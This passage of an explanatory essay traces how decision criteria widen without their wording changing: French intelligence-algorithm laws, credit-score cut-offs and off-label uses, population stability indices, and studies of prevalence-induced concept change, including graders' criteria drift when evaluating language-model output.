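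Counts based on keywords can be too low or too high. They leave out an officer who types only "investigation", whatever the purpose, and a search marked "protest" may concern an assault that happened at one. Even a specific entry can be hard to interpret. In May 2025 a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but documents released later showed that his office had opened an investigation into the death of the foetus.

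The logs are good evidence of what officers use the network for, but weaker evidence that its use has widened. To show widening, an auditor would need the purposes each town approved when it bought the cameras, and logs from the early years to compare with recent ones. A fixed menu of reasons would make searches easier to count by purpose, but it would have hidden the Texas case if the officer had chosen "missing person".

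French legislators have written similar purposes into law. RIPOST lets the state keep licence-plate data for a year and lets police consult the history outside a criminal investigation. The intelligence services can also run algorithms on people's movements. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes this access as effectively a new intelligence technique.

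### Why the next purpose costs so little

Once a surveillance system exists, a new purpose only has to be worth the cost of adding it, not the cost of building the system. Suppose a network for scanning connection data would cost 100 million euros to build, and adding a purpose once it is running would cost 5 million. If using the network to detect drug traffickers is worth 20 million, that purpose is worth adding, even though it would not have justified building the network. Later purposes can be added on the same basis, so the system may end up with mostly uses that could not have justified building it on their own.

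This is rational, since the money has already been spent and the tool is still useful. The trouble starts when officials treat the intrusion as something that has already happened too. In 2015 Parliament had to decide whether terrorism was grave enough to justify scanning the connection data of people under no suspicion. By 2025 the scanning was already taking place, and Parliament had to decide whether to add one more kind of threat to the list. Members could easily regard the additional intrusion as small, although every new purpose leads the software to flag people it would not have flagged before.

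Earlier approvals also make later ones easier. Jourda notes that the Senate's law committee approved both measures in article 18, and that they repeated provisions it had adopted before. A committee that has accepted an argument twice would need a reason to reject it the third time. The Council's decision gave the committee such a reason for web addresses, but the committee considered that the new conditions resolved the Council's objection.

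The French Parliament has mostly extended the expiry dates on surveillance measures, although such dates should work against this expansion by forcing a legislature to decide again. It moved the deadline for the original algorithm from 2018 to 2020 and then to 2021, when it removed the deadline altogether. It postponed the deadline for foreign interference and national defence two years before it was due. The cameras lost their legal basis in 2025 only because the extension was in the wrong bill, and they later regained it. An expiry date also makes the first vote easier, since members with doubts can tell themselves that the measure is temporary.

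Section 215 also had an expiry date, and Congress renewed the section several times while the telephone programme was secret. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not give other members a classified paper describing the programme. The deadline of 1 June 2015 came two years after the leak and less than a month after the appeals court's ruling, and this time Congress ended bulk collection. The section itself lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal. An expiry date can therefore stop a system if enough legislators know what it does and are willing to let it end, but if they don't know, it is easier for them to renew it.

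### Did the evaluations inform the votes?

One objection is that a parliament may change its mind. French voters elected the members who extended the algorithm, the texts were public, and the Constitutional Council struck down what it found excessive. If members decide that drug trafficking has become as serious a threat as terrorism, they are entitled to authorize the same tool against both. Koops's term "function creep" also doesn't fit very well, since it refers to changes that people barely notice.

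The record supports much of this reply. Thillaye's report says that Parliament had progressively widened the use of the algorithm, and it goes through the steps from 2015 onwards. Members who read it could see the total change as well as the latest addition, which is more than the county council in the benefits example would learn from fourteen separate memos.

The choice of bills makes public debate about surveillance less likely. La Quadrature du Net goes further and objects that a "strategy of small steps" prevents any real debate about video surveillance, which seems too strong for a measure that Parliament has debated repeatedly. As the group says, most of the attention to RIPOST went to its penalties for illegal rave parties. The algorithm's extension was one article in a law that adds 36 billion euros to military spending, and Großwald's summary of that law covers the money, strategic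 stocks and procurement, but not the algorithm.

The reply is weakest on evidence. A democratic decision to continue an experiment should take some account of how the experiment went, and the timing often made that difficult:

- In 2017 there was no experience with the algorithm to evaluate.
- The evaluation of the cameras reached the public before Parliament voted to extend their use, but it was unfavourable in several respects, and the later laws extended the technology to more places anyway.
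- Intelligence Online reported in *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), on 5 June, that six algorithms were in service and that the government had sent a report on their use against terrorism to the heads of the law and defence committees. By then the Assembly had already passed the bill at its first reading.
- The 2026 law calls for a report on foreign interference and national defence before 1 July 2026. That was the day of the final vote, and negotiators from the two chambers had settled the text on 11 June.

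Members may have learned enough from closed hearings, so none of this proves that they ignored the evidence. The services also have good reasons not to publish the patterns they look for. *Amendement n° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this secrecy by sending the delegation for intelligence a version of the evaluation reports with examples of the algorithms. The final law contains a similar requirement, so a few members can check whether an algorithm still resembles what Parliament had in mind, while the rest have to rely on those members' judgement.

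The next report on all the newer purposes is due by 1 January 2029, six months before they expire. To help members decide, it would need to include not only the number of matches but also how many of the people identified turned out to pose a threat, whether the services already knew about those people from other sources, and how the parameters had changed since each algorithm's first authorisation.

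## How credit scores acquire new inputs, new cut-offs and new uses

Credit scoring is a good example of how criteria widen when no legislature has to vote. The French government has to go back to Parliament whenever it wants to use its algorithm for a new purpose. If a bank wants to refuse more borrowers, only its own managers have to agree, and a landlord who wants to start checking credit records has to ask only the tenant.

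A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. The best-known American one is the FICO score, named after its developer, Fair Isaac. The classic version runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. According to *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, it ranks people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months.

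### From a credit file to a refusal

An application for a loan typically goes through these steps:

1. Lenders send records of loans, balances and late payments to credit bureaus, which keep a file on each borrower. The three main US bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.
2. A scoring company studies old files to find out which entries were common among people who later fell behind, and builds a formula from them.
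3. The formula turns an applicant's current file into a score.
4. The lender compares the score with its cut-off.
5. The lender applies rules of its own, such as a minimum income or no recent bankruptcy.
6. A loan officer may override the result, either to approve someone below the cut-off or to refuse someone above it.
7. The lender sets the interest rate and the credit limit.

The scoring company does not control how a lender uses its scores, so a lender can change whom it refuses while the formula stays the same. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a year, and 3,000 applicants score below its cut-off of 660. Loan officers approve 300 of them anyway, so the bank refuses 2,700. The bank then adds a rule against anyone who has taken out another loan in the past two months, which excludes 500 people with scores above 660. It also stops letting loan officers override the cut-off, because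 overrides slow down online applications. The bank now refuses 3,500 people, nearly 30% more, although the formula, the cut-off and the applicants are the same.

Overrides are the hardest part to audit because they depend on individual judgement. Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, cites research on loan officers who looked for the reasons behind a low score and took punctuality and politeness as signs of good character. Such discretion can help someone whose score fell after an illness, but it can also bring back the prejudice that US regulators hoped scoring would remove. The FDIC expects banks to track how overridden loans perform. This shows whether the exceptions worked out financially, but not whether the bank still makes them for the same kinds of people.

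In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, adopted FICO scores to classify loans and made 660 the line between prime and subprime. According to Kiviat, the decision surprised Fair Isaac, the company that developed the scores. By 2001, US bank regulators were also treating a score of 660 or below as a sign of subprime lending.

The effect of a cut-off can change while its number stays the same. In 2006 the three bureaus introduced a rival score, VantageScore, which then ran from 501 to 990, and the FDIC warned that people would probably score higher on it than on FICO's scale. A bank that switched to VantageScore and kept its cut-off at 660 would have loosened its lending standards considerably. Larger card issuers often use two scores at once, each with its own cut-off. They accept people who pass both and refuse people who fail both. For people who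 pass only one, they use past losses to decide which combinations of scores to accept, so they can change whom they accept in this group without changing either cut-off.

The consequences of a low score have also changed. In the late 1980s and 1990s, lenders began to charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. Kiviat writes that since the mid-1990s they have increasingly used scores to predict profit, and that a customer who occasionally misses a payment but never defaults can be more profitable than one who always pays on time. This change is closer to what Koops calls a transformation than a higher cut-off would be, because lenders that used to predict who would repay now also predict who will bring in the most revenue.

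Card companies often test such changes by trying a new strategy, the "challenger", on some accounts and keeping the current one, the "champion", on the rest. If the challenger does better, it can become the champion, and the next challenger is tested against it. The method does not require anyone to look back at the strategy the board first approved.

### How scores reached insurers, landlords and employers

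Credit records had uses outside lending long before anyone turned them into scores. American bureaus were already selling their files to landlords and employers in the late 19th century, and in 1970 Congress listed insurance and employment among the permissible uses. Lending-only use was therefore never the baseline for the files, but it is a more reasonable baseline for the score, which Fair Isaac built to predict repayment. Rona-Tas (2017), in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, calls any use outside lending "off-label", by analogy with prescribing a drug for a condition the regulator hasn't approved it for.

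Insurers have the best evidence for their use of credit data. Fair Isaac introduced a credit-based score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. To build such a score, developers search the credit files of past customers for entries that predicted the losses on their policies. They reuse the credit data but fit a new formula to predict insurance losses. In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study ordered by Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the fifteen largest car insurers all used such scores. Competition had helped to spread them. In the early 1990s, Progressive used better predictions to find drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, and the rivals responded by improving their own predictions.

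The FTC concluded that the scores predict the number and total cost of car insurance claims. Their use raised the average predicted risk of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers. Only a small part of the increases, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points respectively, came from the score acting as a stand-in for race or ethnicity. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted equally well with smaller differences between groups.

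It could not establish why the scores work. Rona-Tas suggests that people with savings pay for a dented bumper themselves to keep their premium down, while poorer people have to claim. If this were the whole explanation, the scores would still predict claims correctly, and the insurer would still have to pay those claims. But a careful driver would then pay more because she is poor, which few people would accept as the purpose of car insurance pricing.

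In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat argues that legislators resisted credit scores when the predictions did not match their ideas of good and bad behaviour, or seemed to hold people accountable for things that weren't their fault. The Society Pages reports that some wanted exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. The public seems to have similar views. In a national survey that Kiviat describes in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, Americans judged some data much fairer to use than others, even after learning that the data predicted claims or defaults.

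By June 2006, 48 US states had regulated insurers' use of credit information in some way. Many followed a model law that forbids insurers to refuse someone or raise a premium on credit information alone. Rona-Tas points out that states scrutinise the price insurers charge each tier of customers, but pay less attention to the rules that put people into tiers. An insurer can therefore raise the minimum score for the better tier, and some customers will pay more even though each tier's price stays the same. The practice has lasted and extends beyond car insurance. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues note that home insurers also report using credit information, and that homeowners with lower scores tend to pay more.

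Landlords usually check credit because someone who has fallen behind on loans may also fall behind on rent. This is a fairly short step from lending, since rent is also a regular payment. But many landlords also read the credit record as evidence of character, and the firms that screen tenants for them make more errors than the credit bureaus do. Applicants' scores can also change. According to Rona-Tas, 15% of the population had a FICO score below 600 before 2008, and 25% did after the financial crisis. A landlord who had always refused people below 600 would have begun to turn away many more applicants under the same rule.

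Employers have the weakest case for using credit data. They receive the credit report rather than a score, and need the person's written consent. Their interest grew after 1988, when Congress banned most of them from using lie detectors. Employers first reasoned that people in financial trouble are more likely to steal at work. They soon treated credit history as a measure of general conscientiousness and integrity, so the justification widened along with the use. In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% checked the credit of at least some candidates. Rona-Tas found the evidence that credit history predicts job performance weak or non-existent.

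Rona-Tas objects even to uses that predict well, because those who use the score in one market ignore the harm this does in others. A mistake in someone's file raises her interest rate, then her insurance premium, and may then prevent her from renting a flat. A bank with many customers loses little from such mistakes, since some favour the borrower and others the bank, but the person with the mistake in her file is harmed wherever the score is used. The score may also help cause what it predicts. A higher premium leaves less money for loan payments, and someone who can't get a job because of her debts can't repay them. Rona-Tas concedes that the evidence for this feedback is weaker than the evidence for errors.

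His remedy is to limit scores to lending through privacy law. The FTC's findings imply that customers with few claims would pay more if insurers could not use credit history. Somebody has to weigh that cost against the harm, because a correlation can only show that a score would be useful for the new purpose.

### Rent, bank accounts and instalment loans

Most of the data that scoring companies now call new have been in use for some time. In 2004 Fair Isaac launched a score for people whose credit files were too thin for the ordinary one. It drew on rent, utility bills, payday loans and bank account use. Since then, such data have also begun to enter the scores of people with ordinary files.

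In July 2025, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for mortgages the two companies buy. That score counts rent payments if they appear in the credit file. Until then, both companies had relied on versions of the FICO score that were about twenty years old. In November 2025, FICO and the data company Plaid announced a new version of a score that adds data on money moving in and out of an applicant's bank account, with the applicant's permission. Earlier that year, FICO had announced scores that include "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay for a purchase in a few instalments. Most of these loans had never appeared in credit files, but Affirm, one of the largest providers, began reporting all of its loans to Experian in April 2025.

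Companies justify the additions mainly as a way to include more people. Kiviat cites an estimate that 26 million Americans had no file at a major bureau and another 19 million had one too thin or too old to score. Someone who has paid rent on time for ten years would benefit if lenders could see that record. Kiviat replies that having a score doesn't guarantee affordable credit, since a low score tends to attract expensive lenders, and that some people might not want credit companies to watch them at all.

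Limiting how lenders may use new data can partly address the widening of credit criteria. Since 2021, Fannie Mae's software has looked for regular rent payments in the bank statements of applicants who give permission, and has counted them only in the applicant's favour. An auditor should record that limit as part of the criterion, because once lenders have the statements, counting missed rent against applicants would take a small change to the software and no new data.

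Inputs can also disappear. In 2022 and 2023, the three bureaus removed paid medical debts and those below $500 from credit reports. A federal rule issued in January 2025 would have removed the rest, but a court in Texas struck it down that July.

### CompuCredit's list of merchants

CompuCredit marketed credit cards to people with poor credit records. One offer promised a limit of up to $3,250 and said customers could use the card to get cash. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the FTC alleged that customers could use only half of their limit until the fourth month, and that during that time the company used an undisclosed score to help review their purchases.

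CompuCredit gave customers a lower score if they took out cash, even though it had advertised this as a benefit of the card. It did the same if they used the card at certain businesses, including pawnshops, bars, pool halls, massage parlours, tyre repair shops and marriage counsellors. It lowered some customers' credit limits as a result, in some cases to less than they already owed, and then charged those customers a fee for exceeding the limit.

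The categories may well have predicted missed payments. Divorce is expensive, for example, and some couples who see a counsellor will divorce. But such a score penalises people for trying to save their marriage, which is the kind of mismatch that the legislators in Kiviat's study objected to.

In 2005, CompuCredit added a sentence to the fine print of at least one mailing to disclose that credit limits could change because of "behavior scoring" and other factors. A cardholder who found this sentence still couldn't have guessed that counselling was one of the behaviours being scored. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 and agreed to provide at least $114 million in redress (FTC, 2008), though the case also covered hidden fees and debt collection.

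CompuCredit settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC alleged that CompuCredit had deceived its customers about the score, not that the list of categories was unfair, so a company with a clear warning on its letters might have been free to use the same categories. The complaint also doesn't trace how the list grew, if it did. The case is good evidence that a lender can apply a hidden criterion to new conduct after approving a customer, but it doesn't show that this happened in small steps.

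### The stability index and what it misses

Lenders do have a standard way to notice change, the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides people into bands, for example by score, and compares the share in each band now with the share in a baseline period. With a for the current share and b for the baseline share, the index is:

PSI = Σ(a − b) · ln(a/b)

If a band has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative, so every band that changed adds a positive amount to the total. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, from a textbook by Lewis. A total below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 means a small change, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change.

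Lenders usually calculate the index on applicants' scores to check whether the people who apply still resemble those on whom the company built the model. Calculated this way, the index detects a population shift but not a new cut-off, because moving the cut-off changes nobody's score. The bank that refused 30% more applicants would therefore get an index of zero.

An auditor can apply the same formula to outcomes instead. The benefits office's fourteen revisions took the flagged share of claims from 5% to 9.9%. With only two bands, flagged and not flagged, the index is:

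(0.099 − 0.05) · ln(0.099/0.05) + (0.901 − 0.95) · ln(0.901/0.95) ≈ 0.0335 + 0.0026 ≈ 0.036

The number of flagged tenants has almost doubled, yet the index is barely a third of the first alert threshold, 0.1. The office could flag nearly 14% of claims before the index reached that threshold. In a real case, the share of FICO scores below 600 rose from 15% to 25% after the financial crisis, which gives an index of only 0.064 on the same two-band calculation.

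Stepwise comparison makes this much worse. The index grows roughly with the square of a change, so when a change is split into many steps, each step produces a very small value. A single 5% revision gives about 0.0001, and all fourteen add up to less than 0.003.

The baseline also moves whenever someone rebuilds the model. Analysts then normally take the recent cases used for the rebuild as the new comparison, and the index starts again from zero. Suppose the benefits office rebuilds its model when it flags 9.9% of claims and then makes another fourteen revisions:

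| Comparison | Earlier share | Later share | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One revision with the version before it | 5.0% | 5.25% | 0.0001 |
| Fourteen revisions with the first version | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.036 |
| The next fourteen with the rebuilt version | 9.9% | 19.6% | 0.077 |
| All twenty-eight with the first version | 5.0% | 19.6% | 0.224 |

The office now flags almost four times as many tenants as the council approved, yet no index it calculated in the ordinary way ever reached 0.1. Analysts sensibly reset the baseline to check whether the current model suits the current applicants, but a reset baseline is the wrong one for detecting widening. The remedy is to keep the first shares on file and calculate the index against them too. Even then, a fourfold increase would count as a "small" change on Lewis's scale.

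The alert lines are also set without regard to chance. As the review notes, Yurdakul and Naranjo showed that the critical value should depend on the size of the sample and the number of bands. With two bands and 40,000 claims in each year, chance would push the index above about 0.0002 only one time in twenty, so 0.036 is far too large to be chance. With ten bands and only 200 people in each sample, chance would push it above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. The two-band index, like a yearly total, does not change when some flagged tenants are replaced by an equal number of others, so an auditor also needs tests that follow individual cases.

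### What outsiders can check

Federal rules require American lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing an applicant, and saying that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. Suppose a bank raises its cut-off from 660 to 700 and refuses someone with a score of 680. Her letter may say that her card balances are too high, but that was equally true a year earlier, when the same bank would have given her the loan. One letter therefore can't reveal a new cut-off. Several years of letters could reveal a new input, because a reason such as "too many recent instalment loans" would appear for the first time.

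Outside lending, the duty to notify customers depends on the baseline used for comparison. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the US Supreme Court considered when an insurer must tell a new customer that credit information led to a higher premium. The Court compared the premium with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored her credit record, not with what someone with an excellent record would pay. Customers with average records may therefore never learn that the insurer checked their credit records.

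Bank supervisors can see more than customers can, but their guidance has become looser. In 2007 the FDIC told its examiners to expect banks to use each model only for its intended purpose, unless they tested and validated it for a new one. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text, still warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, but describes good practice as "considering additional analysis of the new usage". It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also says that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew the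 OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, AI agents or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A bank could argue that its cut-off and its rule against recent loans are such fixed rules. Supervisors would then review the score carefully but might pay little attention to the cut-off and the rule, which are the easiest parts of the decision to change. The guidance is addressed to banks, so it does not apply to landlords, employers or insurers.

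European law has gone further in treating the score itself as a decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the bureau described its method in general terms but kept the details and their weights secret, arguing that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law allows such decisions only under certain conditions, and people can usually demand that a human review them. The Court wanted to close a gap, because otherwise the bureau would have had no duty to explain the decision, and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

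The ruling matters less where a lender gives real weight to other information. It also doesn't limit what goes into a score or require a comparison between versions. A second judgment, in February 2025, made the duty to explain more specific. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that sending her a complicated formula was not enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

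Such an explanation covers the criteria in force on the day of the refusal, so detecting widening would require asking the same question about the same data under an earlier version. SCHUFA has made this a little easier by announcing a simpler score for 2026, based on twelve published criteria that people can check. If it also publishes every revision, anyone who keeps the old table of points can work out how a change affected their score, though they will still have to ask the bank what its cut-off is.

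## How people and AI models stretch a rule whose wording has not changed

A published table of points, like the one SCHUFA announced, gives the same score for the same file whoever adds up the points. Many other criteria leave more to the judgment of the person applying them. In the benefits office, intake clerks tick a box marked "income unclear", and caseworkers decide whether a tenant's payslips look suspicious. "Unclear" and "suspicious" can come to cover more tenants without anyone editing the rules. Programmers interpret a vague rule once, when they code it, but a caseworker, or a language model doing the caseworker's job, interprets it again for every claim.

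### Telling cases apart and drawing the line

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 flagged claims, 200 of them from tenants who hid wages. She marks 84% of those 200 claims as suspicious, along with 16% of the 800 honest ones. A year later, with a similar set of claims, she marks 92% of the dishonest claims and 27% of the honest ones. She now catches more fraud because she is readier to call a claim suspicious, not because she is better at recognising fraud.

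Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. It assumes that each claim makes a weaker or stronger impression on the reviewer, that fraudulent claims make a stronger one on average, and that she says yes whenever the impression exceeds her threshold. Two numbers then describe her judgement. With H for the share of fraudulent claims she marks and F for the share of honest ones, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, define them as:

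d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The first number, d′, measures how well she tells the two kinds of claim apart, and zero means she is guessing. The second, c, is her threshold. Above zero she leans towards no, and below zero towards yes. (Psychologists call c the "criterion", but it describes one person's habit of judgement, not a rule that anyone wrote.)

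In the first year, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. In the second year the values are 1.4 and −0.6, so d′ is still 2 but c has fallen to −0.4. The criterion has widened in practice, although the rule in the staff manual is the same.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that people's judgements can shift just because clear examples of a category become rare. In the first experiment, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and said whether each one was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half the dots came from the blue end. After 200 dots, that share fell gradually to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other.

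By the end, the first group was calling dots blue that it had not called blue at the start. The other group's answers to the same colours hardly changed, so tiredness or practice cannot explain the shift. Six more experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | Participants | Items each person judged | What was different | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Students knew only that the mix might vary | Widened |
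| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | A warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Instructions to stay consistent, with a bonus for some | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | A sudden drop in blue dots for some | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots became more common | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces became rare | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | Widened |

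In the third experiment, Levari and colleagues promised a $10 bonus to each of the five most consistent people. In their statistical model, the difference from the stable group was about 30% smaller for people with both the instructions and the bonus than for people with neither. Instructions alone did not help, and people who received only those shifted slightly more than people with neither. A few $10 prizes are a weak incentive, so a stronger one might work better.

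In the fourth experiment, people's idea of blue widened about as much when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% at once as when it fell in stages. A change in the cases can therefore shift people's judgement even when it is sudden or easy to notice.

In the last experiment, the one closest to office work, students played members of a committee that approves research on human participants. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using other people's ratings. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

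Rejecting the itching study may well be right. Levari and colleagues point out that such questions have no objectively correct answer, which is why they could not calculate d′ and c. Their results show that people became inconsistent, but not that the later answers were worse. Still, a researcher whose proposal arrived late faced a stricter committee than one who had submitted an equally ethical proposal an hour earlier, though nobody had decided to make the standard stricter.

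This kind of widening can also leave the total number of marked claims almost unchanged. Suppose fraud in the benefits office falls, so that only 50 of the reviewer's 1,000 claims are fraudulent instead of 200, and her threshold moves from 0 to −0.4. She marked 295 claims before the change and marks 307 after it, but the number of honest tenants she marks has risen from 127 to 261. A manager who saw only the totals would conclude that fraud was as common as before. A population shift and a widening are usually rival explanations for a change in the count, but here the shift causes the widening, and their effects on the count almost cancel out.

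### When rarity makes people stricter

People who search images for something rare, such as airport screeners looking for guns or radiologists screening for cancer, tend to make the opposite mistake and miss it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in laboratory versions of such tasks, making the target rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people's thresholds for saying yes were on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, did not change reliably, so they recognised targets as well as before but said yes less often.

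The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than reported. Small studies reported more extreme results than large ones, which can happen when journals mostly publish striking findings. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the necessary data were missing. But the direction of the effect was so consistent that they expect future studies of visual search to find the same direction.

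Feedback partly explains why the search experiments conflict with the dot study. In many search experiments, the researchers tell people after each answer whether it was right, but Levari and colleagues did not. Across the search studies, this feedback increased the shift towards strictness by almost one standard deviation. Summaries after a whole block of answers had no reliable effect, though all six estimates came from a single publication.

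In an earlier experiment with coloured dots, Lyu and colleagues produced both effects with the same task. As blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more dots blue, and people with feedback called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance their two kinds of mistake. Once blue dots are rare, most of the mistakes that feedback reveals are dots wrongly called blue, so people say "blue" less often. People without feedback know only how often they have said "blue". If they rarely say it, they can't tell whether blue dots have become rare or they have become too strict, so they may loosen their criterion even though it wasn't too strict.

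The kind of category probably matters as well. Most people agree on what a gun is, but not on where purple becomes blue. Judging whether two photographs show the same person falls somewhere in between, and experiments that gave participants no feedback on this task had mixed results. One found that people said yes more readily when the target was rare, another found a small effect in that direction, and a third found no significant change.

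### Tests on medical images and mental illness

In a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, people judged images of white blood cells, some of which were blasts, abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. The researchers analysed the answers of 25 novices and 21 medical specialists, most of them laboratory technologists. Each person judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In both rounds, half of the first 120 images showed blasts, and then the share dropped to 20%.

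With feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rare, though the specialists changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Among people who did the round without feedback first, the threshold moved slightly towards yes, from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for specialists, but chance could easily explain differences that small. The drop to 20% was also much milder than the drop to 6% that Levari and colleagues used, so the study is a weaker test of the same effect.

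One result suggests that feedback can still affect judgments after it stops. Novices who had the round with feedback first were still strict in the next round, although half the cells were blasts again, and they did not adjust over the following 120 images. A reviewer's threshold may therefore partly reflect the claims she saw in her training or her last job.

Two other studies tested people without feedback:

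- Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students in Germany which of 240 statements described a mental illness. The statements ranged from being unable to tell what is real to smacking one's lips while eating. As clear signs of illness became rare, the students' concept of mental illness widened, but the effect was small (an odds ratio of 1.66). A study of this size would detect such an effect only about two times in three, so the result needs repeating.
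- Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, showed X-rays to doctors and medical students. Fractures appeared in 80% of one set and 20% of the other. People who dealt with hip fractures in their daily work were stricter with the second set, while the others were readier to see a fracture. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and neither group's change was significant on its own.

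If the X-ray result is real, prior knowledge may explain it. Lyu and colleagues note that people who know a target is rare tend to become stricter even without feedback, for example when researchers tell them the exact share of targets before they start. A specialist may bring a similar expectation from the clinic. In Levari's second experiment, the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer but did not say how rare, which may be why the warning did not prevent the widening.

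### Which way a fraud reviewer would move

When obvious fraud becomes rare, a reviewer who has no clear standard for "suspicious" and never learns whether she was right is likely to mark more borderline claims as suspicious. A two-week gap in someone's payslips looks minor next to a forged payslip, but it may be the worst problem in the pile once the forgeries are gone. The shift may be small, and an experienced reviewer's standard may not change at all.

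Feedback would change this prediction. If the office told her the true outcome of every claim soon after she decided, she would probably mark fewer claims as suspicious and so miss more of the remaining fraud. In practice, the office checks only the claims she marks, so she would hear about honest tenants she had marked but not about fraud she had missed. This should also make her mark fewer claims.

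The direction could reverse again if she heard mostly about missed fraud, from newspapers or an angry auditor. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which people screened mammograms that rarely showed cancer. They began to mark too many images when exaggerated feedback stressed the cancers they had missed. A manager who wants to predict how reviewers will drift should therefore find out which mistakes they hear about.

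How far caseworkers would drift is much harder to predict. The blood-cell test took the novices about an hour, but a caseworker may apply a rule with the same wording for years. The drift could level off after the first week, or it could continue each time the clearest remaining cases disappear.

### Graders who revise their criteria as they work

People who grade the output of AI systems often change their standard on purpose, unlike the students who judged dots. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grading criteria into automatic checks. A language model had extracted names and other entities from 100 tweets. As the practitioners graded some of its answers as good or bad, they kept revising what they meant by good. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

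Sometimes a participant added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake. In other cases, participants reinterpreted an existing criterion without rewording it. Two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any answer that contained something else. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass an answer if most of its entities were proper nouns. This looser reading moved the standard towards what the model already produced.

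Shankar and colleagues partly defend such revisions as learning. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading also shows them what their criteria are. For example, a tweet might mention Nike only in the hashtag #Nike. One participant thought the model should leave the company out, while another wanted it included without the hash sign. Few people would think of this question before seeing such a tweet. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely in advance, so tools should make it easy to revise criteria and checks together.

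This defence is convincing while a team is still designing a system and nobody depends on the grades. It is weaker once the decisions affect people, because a tenant whose claim is reviewed on Monday faces a different standard from one reviewed on Friday. Learning can still be legitimate then if the reviewer can state what she has learned and applies it to earlier cases too. If she realises that a sister's birthday present isn't income, she should reopen the claims she marked last month because of similar gifts. The students with the dots could not have done this, since they had no new rule to state.

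A reviewer who matches her earlier decisions treats tenants equally but may repeat a mistake she has already noticed. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, only to match earlier grades. The study doesn't show how common either habit is, since it followed nine volunteers for one session each, on a task that had no consequences.

### Model judges that keep to their own standard

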